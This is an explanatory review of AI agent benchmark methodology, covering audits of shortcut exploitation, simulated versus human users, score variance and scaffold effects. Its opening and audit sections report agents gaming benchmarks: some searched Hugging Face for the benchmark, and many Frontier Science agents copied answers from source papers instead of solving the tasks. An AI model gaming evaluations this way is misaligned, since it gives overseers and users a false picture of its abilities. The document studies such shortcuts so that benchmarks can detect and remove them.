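The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents across several benchmarks, found that some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, instead of solving the task. This was a clear attempt to use a published answer, but the search alone doesn't prove that the agent found the answer or that its score was too high. Establishing that requires checking what the search returned and whether the agent used it.

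### How often shortcuts affected scores

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. A program picked out suspicious events in each run, and a judge model, usually GPT-5.5, examined them along with the task's rules, the agent's submission and the grader's output. The judge had to cite evidence for each step from the exposure to the score, and a program checked that the evidence existed.

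The results varied greatly. The table groups the benchmarks by how the researchers selected the runs and how often they found misleading credit.

| Runs | Number audited | Misleading credit |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) |
| Five sets chosen because the runs looked suspicious | 478 | 55 (11.5%) |
| All other runs | 1,377 | 21 (1.5%) |

The two highest rates come from tests of scientific research and of automated research and engineering. Frontier Science accounts for 331 of the 431 cases. The other benchmarks mostly cover software, web research and machine learning. The audit includes no customer-service benchmarks like τ-bench or tests of tool failures like ToolMaze, so it can't show how common shortcuts are in those.

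The 67.0% for Frontier Science is also a share of passing runs only. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 together passed 494 of 960 attempts, or 51%. If every run with misleading credit had failed without the shortcut, the pass rate would have been 17%. The pass rate without the shortcut would probably be higher than that, because some of those runs might have succeeded anyway.

In most of the Frontier Science cases, the agent found the research paper behind the task and copied its solution. The agent still needed to plan a search, and a persistent agent had a better chance of finding the paper. But the task was supposed to test whether the agent could work out the science itself.

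The judge was fairly reliable at detecting copied answers. People labelled 53 of the Frontier Science runs by hand and found 38 in which the agent had copied from the source. The judge caught 29 of these and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out the answer. Its misses outnumbered its false alarms, so the audit may have undercounted copied answers.

### Measuring the effect of a shortcut

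The number of misleading runs doesn't show how much a shortcut changes the score. For that, Shao and colleagues use the difference

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. If an agent scores 0.90 on the flight task when the answer is in the notes and 0.60 when the designers remove it, $G$ is 0.30.

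This gap ranged from 0.447 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the five cases where it could be calculated. The largest gap came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. The smallest came from Frontier Science, where runs that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. In another case, the order of the data revealed part of the answer, and using that information raised a method's score from 0.018 to 0.639.

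These examples show how bad the problem can get, but not how bad it typically is. Shao and colleagues built the data-order case themselves to test their method, and took two others from faults that another benchmark's makers had already reported. They also measured the gap only where they had a fair score for comparison, so for most of the misleading runs in the audit, nobody knows what the agent would have scored without the shortcut.

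### How designers can check for planning

A benchmark meant to measure planning should include the score of a simple baseline that can't look ahead. In the flight task, this could be a program that always books the cheapest available option, so it would book Flight A and fail. If a program like this does nearly as well as the best agents across a whole benchmark, high scores on that benchmark are weak evidence of foresight.

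A simple program makes a better no-planning baseline than a language model told not to plan, because the designers know exactly what the program takes into account. CostBench has such a baseline, which picks the tool with the lowest average cost per step. GPT-5 found the cheapest plan far more often than this baseline did, so most of GPT-5's score can't come from following the same rule. A different simple rule might do better, so designers should try several.

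Designers can also include choices that the agent can't undo. The agent must be able to find out what it needs to know before it makes one, or the task will test luck. In the flight task, the agent must be able to see the hotels' check-in times before it pays for a flight.

It helps to pair each of these tasks with one in which the tempting option is right, as with forbidden and allowed requests. If Hotel C accepted late arrivals, Flight A with Hotel C would cost $400 and be the best choice. An agent that had learned to always avoid the cheapest flight would then fail one of the two tasks.

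Private versions of a task, with changes to details such as names, prices and opening hours, can reveal whether an agent has memorised the public ones. If an agent does much better on the public versions, it may have seen their answers. But the private versions could also be harder. Designers can check this by comparing how well people and simple programs do on both. Changing details may not remove a shortcut. For example, if the customer's notes contain the answer in both versions, an agent can copy it in both.

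When designers find a shortcut, they should remove it, change as little else as possible, and run the same agents again. For example, if an agent can find a task's answer online, blocking the pages that contain it gives a fairer comparison than turning off web search. Without search, the agent might also lose information it legitimately needs, and the drop in its score would exaggerate the effect of the shortcut.

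Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, agents, scaffold or grader change. A benchmark can pass one audit and fail the next even if its tasks stay the same, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier agents missed.

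## Do simulated users stand in for real ones?

In benchmarks like τ-bench, a model plays the customer, so the agent's score depends partly on how that model behaves. If the simulated customer gives the agent all the information at once, a task that should require careful planning can become easy.

### How a simulated user works

Designers give the model written instructions covering what the customer wants and knows and how they should behave, including what to hold back until the agent asks. The model reads the conversation so far, writes the customer's next message, and ends the conversation when it decides the customer is finished.

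*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026) adds conditional rules to the instructions for its banking tasks. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer then mentions finding one of them in a jacket pocket. Every agent that gets this far has to revise its plan at the same point.

Benchmarks use simulated users because a recorded conversation contains no replies to new questions, and testing with real people takes too long. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected a person to need 35 to 40 minutes to play the customer in four τ-bench tasks. At that rate, running one agent four times on all 165 tasks would take about 100 hours of human time.

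Here is an invented example of what can go wrong. Maria, a simulated user, wants to move her Friday flight to Saturday. She has to land before noon, but her instructions are to mention this only if the agent asks about times. They include her email address but no phone number.

If Maria opens with "I need to change my flight", the agent has to work out what it needs to know and ask about times before it picks a flight. But the model playing Maria might open with "Please move my Friday flight to Saturday, and make sure I land before noon." The agent can then search right away, so an agent that would never have asked about times can still pass.

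Suppose the agent asks the simulated customer for an email address or phone number to identify her, and the model playing her makes up a phone number. The agent finds no such customer and asks her to check, but she repeats the number. The airline's policy forbids changes for customers the agent can't identify, so an agent that follows the policy will fail however well it plans.

### Putting people in the customer's place

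Seshadri and colleagues first varied only the model that played the customer. The agent was always GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which attempted all 115 retail tasks three times with each customer model.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success (%), with standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 ± 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 ± 3.5 |

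The same agent scored almost 9 points higher when one model simulated the customer than when another did. Chance may explain some of this gap, and the tasks may have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data. Still, two agents' scores are hard to compare unless the same model simulated the customer for both.

The team then had people play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then took three from each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four tasks with the GPT-4o agent, and τ-bench's usual grader scored the results.

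The agent succeeded in 45.2% of the US participants' conversations, against 50% with the simulated customer. These averages are close because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. The calibration error stops them from cancelling:

$$\text{error} = \sum_i w_i \, |h_i - s_i|$$

Here $h_i$ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level $i$, $s_i$ is its success rate with the simulated customer, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 0% of the time with the simulated customer and 30.8% with US participants. On the tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. If these were the only two levels and had equal weights, the error would be (30.8 + 21.0)/2 = 25.9 points. The error over all six levels was 15.1 points.

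Part of this error probably comes from how the team set the levels. An agent that can solve a task 10% of the time will fail all five runs more often than not, and the task then counts as 0%. Some fresh runs with the same simulated customer would therefore also succeed on the hardest tasks. This doesn't obviously explain why people did worse at the 60% level, but that result comes from only three tasks.

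A benchmark with a single simulated customer would not have shown that the agent did better with some groups than with others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. The gap in success remained after the team allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although the smaller of those two groups had only 22 participants. In India, Kenya and Nigeria, where all the participants were under 35, success ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

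The team also read 45 failed conversations with the simulated customer and 45 with people to find out who was at fault. With the simulated customer, the agent alone was at fault in 22 and the customer alone in 18. With people, the agent alone was at fault in 11 and the customer alone in 28. A developer who studied only simulated failures could therefore underestimate how often misunderstandings and incomplete requests cause failures. But some of the participants' mistakes may have come from misreading the instruction, because they were acting out someone else's request, whereas real customers usually know what they want.

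### A larger comparison

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent on all 165 τ-bench tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States and had three of them play the customer in each task. They also ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with four models trained to imitate users or sound human than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the instructions.

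The simulated customers also wrote differently. The table gives the share of the customer's messages, in per cent, that had each feature.

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite phrase, such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Change of approach, such as "let's try…" | 8.4 | 19.1 |

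A program counted these features by matching words, so the figures are approximate. For instance, it counted "instead" as a change of approach even when the customer was only describing an exchange.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, then confirmed the item, order number and refund method in one message. The person took eight turns to finish and GPT-4o took three.

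To compare the simulators, the team gave each one a score from 0 to 100 for every feature:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2 \min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100,$$

where $M$ is the model's figure and $H$ is the figure for people. GPT-4o's similarity on politeness is about 48. An overall index combines four groups of such features with the calibration error and a comparison of how people and models rated the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1 from 2025, scored 76.0 on this index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. All 31 models predate the current generation.

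The calibration results are more favourable to the simulators. Groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points on this measure, while GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6 and GPT-5.1 by 17.2. So GPT-4o predicted the agent's success at each level of difficulty almost as well as another group of people would have, even though its writing was quite unlike theirs. Seshadri and colleagues give no human baseline, which makes their 15.1 points harder to interpret.

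Models were also unreliable when they rated the agent after the conversation. GPT-5.1 gave higher marks than people did for how human the agent seemed and for whether the customer would use it again. People also disagreed with τ-bench's grader, judging 70.6% of the runs it marked as failures to be successes. These raters may have missed wrong changes to the database, but some of τ-bench's answer keys are also wrong, so the disagreement doesn't show which verdicts were right.

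Prompting the simulated user to behave more realistically didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Overall, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

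### How often simulated users break their instructions

Shi and colleagues found far fewer problems when they looked for errors that could decide the outcome. They took two conversations from each of their 97 banking tasks, all with GPT-5.2 simulating the customer. Two people with customer service experience labelled every customer message for faults such as made-up identity details or contradictory requests. Only 4 of the 194 conversations contained a fault that could have made a correct agent fail.

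Other teams report much higher error rates. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, adapted τ²-Bench to five languages used in Southeast Asia and had a judge model look for critical errors. Yano and colleagues tested three models as the customer for J-tau, the Japanese version of τ-bench, and chose GLM-5.2, which made the fewest errors. The ranges in the table cover different languages or agents.

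| Team | Model playing the customer | Language | Who looked for errors | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | English | People | 2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | English | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Five others | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22–31% |
| Yano and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Japanese | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18–24% |
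| Yano and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B | Japanese | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34–50% |
| Yano and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Japanese | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42–52% |

The customer model, the tasks, the language and the judge all vary, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. The judge models may also be stricter than people. With GLM-5.2 as both agent and customer, GPT-5.6 Sol found critical errors in 23.9% of conversations, but about 10% of runs failed in the main results for that pairing, so many of the errors it called critical probably didn't cause a failure.

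The judge blamed the simulated customer for 36 of GLM-5.2's 63 failures on the Japanese retail tasks, and the agent for 23. In most of those 36, the customer ended the conversation before the agent had finished. Yano and colleagues traced this to the general guidelines for playing a customer, which the model playing the customer followed less faithfully in Japanese. When they gave it the guidelines in English, the customer caused only 12 failures, and the agent's successes rose from 279 to 305 out of 342.

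Shi and colleagues' low error rate is compatible with the differences Zhou and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A simulated customer who politely answers every question in full sentences breaks no instruction, so it would pass an error check, but it may still be much easier to serve than a person who types three words and forgets the order number. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers lack the slang, ambiguity and varied expertise of real ones.

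An error check therefore shows whether the simulated customer made a task unfair, but estimating how the agent would do with people requires a comparison with people. The two comparisons described here each had people talk to only one agent, so neither shows whether testing with simulated customers ranks agents in the wrong order. The ranking holds if an easy customer adds about 10 points to every agent's score, but not if agents that are bad at asking questions gain the most. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing all agents with simulated customers, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

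### Customers who don't cooperate

Designers can also make the simulated customer difficult on purpose. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built four kinds of difficult customer, who:

- ask for services that the agent's tools can't provide
- chat about unrelated subjects, and complain if the agent ignores this
- get angry when the agent fails or takes too long
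- send very short messages, or messages cut off partway

The task would be impossible if a difficult customer never gave the agent the necessary facts, so the team split each customer's goal into pieces of information and used a second model to track which pieces the customer had passed on. If a message was cut off, the tracker marked the missing part as unsent so that the customer would say it later. Another check stopped the customer from leaving too early. The team discarded and repeated any conversation in which the agent still hadn't received all the information.

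The table gives success rates in per cent on 157 τ-bench tasks, each run four times. All three agents use models from 2025 or earlier.

| Customer | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.5 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| Asks for unavailable services | 41.7 | 36.8 | 18.5 |
| Chats about other subjects | 39.5 | 32.3 | 14.7 |
| Impatient | 45.1 | 37.6 | 17.8 |
| Sends incomplete messages | 45.4 | 39.3 | 16.4 |

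Unrelated chat did the most harm because it made agents more likely to leave out a necessary tool call. GPT-4.1-mini handled impatience alone well, but its success rate fell to 33.8% when the customer was both impatient and talkative.

Telling the model that plays the customer to be difficult was a weaker test than the full method. On a separate set of booking tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded about 93% of the time with cooperative customers. When customers both chatted and sent incomplete messages, its success rate fell to 87.6% if the behaviour was only described in the prompt, and to 76.1% under the full method.

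An agent trained on cooperative customers may be unprepared for difficult ones. Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on successful bookings with cooperative customers. It then succeeded 91.6% of the time with similar customers, but only 61.2% of the time when customers also asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to the training data raised the 61.2% to 85.7%.

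These tests show which customer behaviours cause trouble for an agent, but they don't predict its average success in use, because most real customers won't behave this way in every conversation. Human raters preferred the team's simulated difficult customers to the prompted ones about 70% of the time, but nobody compared the simulated customers' behaviour with that of real customers on the same tasks.

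A customer can also be cooperative but wrong. In one of Shi and colleagues' banking tasks, the agent files a dispute and learns that it is under review. The customer then says that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking. Unlike Maria's made-up phone number, this false statement is part of the task, and the agent has the information to catch it.

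### When the customer can act too

In τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, only the customer's tools can operate the phone. Shi and colleagues also give the customer some actions in their banking tasks. They describe this as a decision process with two actors, in which each action comes from either the agent or the customer, and each actor sees only part of the state.

The agent then has to plan the steps and decide who will do each one. It has to explain the customer's steps in ordinary language, wait, and find out whether they worked. If the customer reports that the phone still has no signal, the agent has to consider whether its diagnosis was wrong or the customer pressed the wrong button.

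Yano and colleagues give an example in which GLM-5.2 chose the right steps but assigned one to the wrong actor. A customer's line was suspended over an unpaid bill. The agent sent a payment request and promised to make the payment itself once the customer approved it. The customer checked the request and told it to go ahead, but only the customer could make the payment, so the agent got stuck and transferred the case to a human. The agent should have asked the customer to pay, checked the bill and then restored the line. A much smaller model, gemma-4-E2B, tried to run a speed test that only the customer could run, got an error and never recovered.

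Tools may also make the simulated customer more reliable. When the customer checked the payment request, a program returned the amount, so the model didn't have to make one up. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, the judge attributed 2 failed runs out of 342 to the customer in the telecom tasks, compared with 36 out of 342 in retail. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, so the tools may not fully explain the gap.

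Agents struggle partly because they don't know who can do what. Yano and colleagues also built a machine-translated Japanese version with Nguyen and colleagues' method, whose prompt tells the agent to ask customers to perform actions on their own devices. In telecom, gpt-oss-120b scored 79.5% on this version and 64.6% on J-tau, and gemma-4-31b scored 63.5% and 44.4%. Yano and colleagues think the extra instructions probably explain the higher scores. But the prompt also tells the simulated customer to use its tools instead of just describing the actions, so some of the gain may have come from a better simulated customer.

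## How much of a score comes from chance and from the software around the model?

An agent's score can change even when the agent hasn't, because the simulated users, the model behind the agent, the environment and the judge can all behave differently from run to run. The score also depends on which tasks were chosen and on the scaffold, the software around the model. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another.

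### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Even at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most likely token, its replies to the same prompt can differ, because tiny rounding differences in the software that runs the model can change which token has the highest probability.

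Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary when the same 500 bug-fixing tasks are repeated. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 task attempts in all. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the higher temperature.

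Two of the runs show how this happens. Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, began the same task with the same 93 tokens of reasoning both times. Then the wording differed slightly, and the first tool calls differed too. In one run the agent searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. In the other it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Environments can vary as well, though most benchmarks reset them before each run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, resets its environment, yet three runs from the same starting state scored between 0.000 and 0.679. But a reset doesn't prevent breakdowns. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found that agents had met a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. It also found that some providers replace a model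 with a different version under the same name without notice.

The judge also adds variation. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) had a judge model grade 40 unchanged submissions several times, and it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated whole runs three times and found that the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When only the judging was repeated, on fixed trajectories, it was 0.95 and 0.79. The set-ups differed slightly and three repeats give only a rough estimate, but the judge may have caused much of the variation.

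### The margin of error

Suppose an agent passes 35 of 50 tasks, or 70%. If those tasks are a random sample of the work it might have to do, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065,$$

where $p$ is the score and $N$ the number of tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, which is 13 points here. The agent's success rate on this kind of work could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. τ-bench's airline domain has 50 tasks, so its scores have margins of about this size. With 500 tasks, the margin would be 4 points.

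Running the same 50 tasks again removes only part of this error. Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of success on task $i$. With $n$ runs per task, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{n}\right)}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ measures how much $p_i$ varies between tasks, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$, the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second part.

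For example, an agent might always pass half of the tasks and pass the other half 40% of the time. It still averages 70%, with $\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = 0.09$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}} = 0.12$. Ten runs per task would reduce the margin from 13 points to 9, but even a thousand couldn't bring it below 8, because a different set of 50 tasks might have included more of the hard ones.

Repeated runs show how well an agent does on the tasks tested. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran a single coding task 52 times for each pairing of model and scaffold. That measures the variation between runs well, but it can't show how the agents would do on other tasks.

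### Comparing two agents

Testing two agents on the same tasks makes a comparison more precise. Suppose agent A passes 70 of 100 tasks and agent B passes 60:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 56 | 14 |
| A fails | 4 | 26 |

If the agents had faced separate samples of 100 tasks, A's 10-point lead would have a margin of error of 13 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Because they faced the same tasks, the margin of error falls to about 8 points. A hard batch of tasks lowers both scores, so it has less effect on the difference between them. Both agents pass 56 of the tasks and both fail 26, so the lead comes from the other 18, of which A passes 14 and the other agent passes 4.

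Even on identical tasks, small improvements take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Their figures follow

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between an agent's runs of the whole benchmark and $\delta$ is the improvement. At the typical $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, a 5-point gain takes 2 runs, a 2-point gain takes 9 and a 1-point gain takes 36. Those figures are for 500 tasks. With 50 tasks of the same kind, $\sigma$ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take nearly 90 runs.

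### Succeeding every time

An average also doesn't show whether an agent is dependable. The measure pass^k, which τ-bench introduced, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Its optimistic counterpart, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds. Two agents that both average 90% can differ in pass^k:

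| Agent | Average | All 8 attempts | At least one of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% | Over 99.9% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 58% | Over 99.9% |

The first agent's figure is $0.9^8$, or about 0.43, and the second's is $(1 + 0.8^8)/2$, or about 0.58. The second agent is more dependable because all its failures fall in half of the tasks, and a company could send those tasks to a human.

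To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task $n$ times, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the successes $c_i$. The estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs of a task, there are 45 ways to choose eight of them, and 9 of those leave out the failure, so the estimate for that task is 20%. Raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%. That shortcut is too high on average, because good luck raises the result more than equally bad luck lowers it.

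ThinkingBox has the most extensive results of this kind. Li and colleagues ran each of its 507 business tasks 20 times per model. The table gives percentages for four of the models, including some from Microsoft's first round of tests.

| Model | Average | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36 | 91.12 | 25.25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70 | 89.35 | 10.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91 | 70.02 | 13.81 |
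| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66 | 84.22 | 3.16 |

GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks every time, failed 45 every time, and got mixed results on the other 334. Claude Opus 5's average score was only about one point higher, but it passed 47.53% of the tasks in all 20 attempts, nearly twice GPT-5.4's share. Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had almost the same average, but Kimi-K2.6 solved more tasks at least once, while Opus 4.6 solved more tasks every time. Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated user, whose replies can also vary between attempts.

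The right measure depends on how the agent will be used. One success in 20 attempts is valuable if a program can pick out the successful attempt and discard the rest, as tests often can for code. It is of little use to a hotel guest if one of the 19 failed attempts cancelled their booking.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. *Key Findings*, from the same project, adds that agents tend to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but take them in a different order. This matters for planning because the order of steps is a large part of a plan.

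### What the scaffold changes

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard was an early large-scale attempt to measure the scaffold's effect. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, on nine benchmarks covering coding, web use, science and customer service.

Scaffolds built for a specific benchmark usually beat a general-purpose scaffold. They did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific results and in 11 of 12 on a coding test. The better scaffold also depended on the model. On a set of live web tasks, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. Cost varied even more than accuracy. Running the whole set cost $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use and $171 with GPT-5 in SeeAct, although their accuracy differed by only two points.

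A scaffold can also invalidate a result. One that came with τ-bench gave the model worked examples taken from the benchmark's own tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, which they then discarded.

ShellBench, from November 2026, covers newer models and has a more complete comparison. Its 100 tasks come from real requests to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant that all the guests can reach and afford. Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model didn't run in one of the scaffolds, so there were 53,100 runs in total. The table gives the success rates (%) of the five best models. Codex is OpenAI's scaffold and Claude Code is Anthropic's.

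| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | Pi | OpenClaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 62.4 | 62.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.1 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 54.6 | 60.0 | 58.7 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 38.1 | 49.4 | 44.6 | 56.0 | 48.7 | 47.4 |

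The scaffolds scored between 42.9% and 45.2% on average across the eleven models that ran in all of them. The choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 4.0% came from particular pairings of model and scaffold and from chance.

These figures understate how much scaffolds matter when choosing between leading models. The model's share is high partly because the weakest model averaged only 18.8%. Among the five models in the table, the model accounted for 65.6% and the scaffold for 16.5%. The scaffold can also change which model scores higher. Astra led Fable by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code.

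The ranking of the scaffolds is much less certain. OpenClaw came first, but four of the five averages were within 0.2 points of each other. Several of the researchers, including Koc, also work on OpenClaw. The order also depended on the grading rules. Many tasks required the agent to name the files it had used. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but 331 failed only because they left out a source. When the team dropped the rules about sources and outdated information, Codex went from fourth to first.

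ShellBench's results also vary between attempts. Astra passed 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three tries but only 48.8% all three times. Koc (2026) notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that the judge graded each run only once, so some of this difference may come from the judge.

### Do models do better in their makers' scaffolds?

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, found signs of a home advantage. They tested models on long tasks, such as building a game in several stages, in their own scaffold and in toolkits from Anthropic and OpenAI. These are average scores out of 100:

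| Model | AgencyBench's scaffold | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |

Both companies' models scored highest in their own company's toolkit, but Opus gained 20.5 points and GPT-5.2 only 1.3, and the comparison used just 10 of the benchmark's 32 scenarios. GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model, also gained 10.6 points in Anthropic's toolkit, so part of Opus's gain may come from the toolkit being good in general.

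ShellBench only partly supports the idea that models do best in their maker's own scaffold. OpenAI's two leading models did far worse in Claude Code than anywhere else, but they did about as well in Pi and Hermes as in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Fable 5.2 did best in Hermes, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.6% in Claude Code and 49.3% in OpenClaw. Avoiding a scaffold that suits a model badly may matter more than using the one its maker built.

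### A common scaffold or each model's best?

If every model runs in the same scaffold, differences in their scores can't come from better tools or a better prompt, but the scaffold may suit some models better than others. Opus 4.5 would have scored well ahead of GPT-5.2 in a test that used Anthropic's toolkit, and well behind it in the same test with OpenAI's.

Letting each model use its best scaffold gives a better idea of what a buyer could get. On ShellBench, Astra in Pi and Fable in Hermes tie at 65.3%. But this approach has its own bias, because the best of five scores probably includes some good luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and testing it on another. They also need to search equally hard for a good scaffold for each model.

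Using the same simple scaffold for every model also makes it easier to measure the models' own planning. If a scaffold keeps a to-do list, checks each result or retries failed calls, it does some of the planning and replanning, and a good score may be due more to the scaffold than to the model. The most informative report gives each model's results in both a simple common scaffold and the scaffold in which it performs best.

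### Limits on effort, steps, money and time

More reasoning costs more and doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and in 21 of them more effort left accuracy unchanged or lower. This is weak evidence that reasoning does harm, because chance would produce about as many falls as rises if effort made no difference. But it suggests that those models didn't benefit reliably.

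Newer models seem to use the extra effort better. On ShellBench, 11 of 12 scored higher at their highest effort setting than at their lowest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% to 48.9%, while the three leading models gained 3 to 4 points. The exception, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell from 60.4% to 56.3%.

A limit on steps affects some agents more than others. In AgencyBench's main experiment, GPT-5.2 had the highest score and averaged 89 rounds of tool calls per scenario, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 36. A limit of 50 would have stopped many of GPT-5.2's runs early and might have cost it the lead. Limits on feedback can matter as much. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both had a pass rate of 28.1% when a simulated user could point out their mistakes once. With two rounds of feedback, GPT-5.2 reached 53.1% and Gemini 37.5%. (AgencyBench calls these figures Pass@1 and Pass@2, but they count rounds of feedback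 and not independent attempts.)

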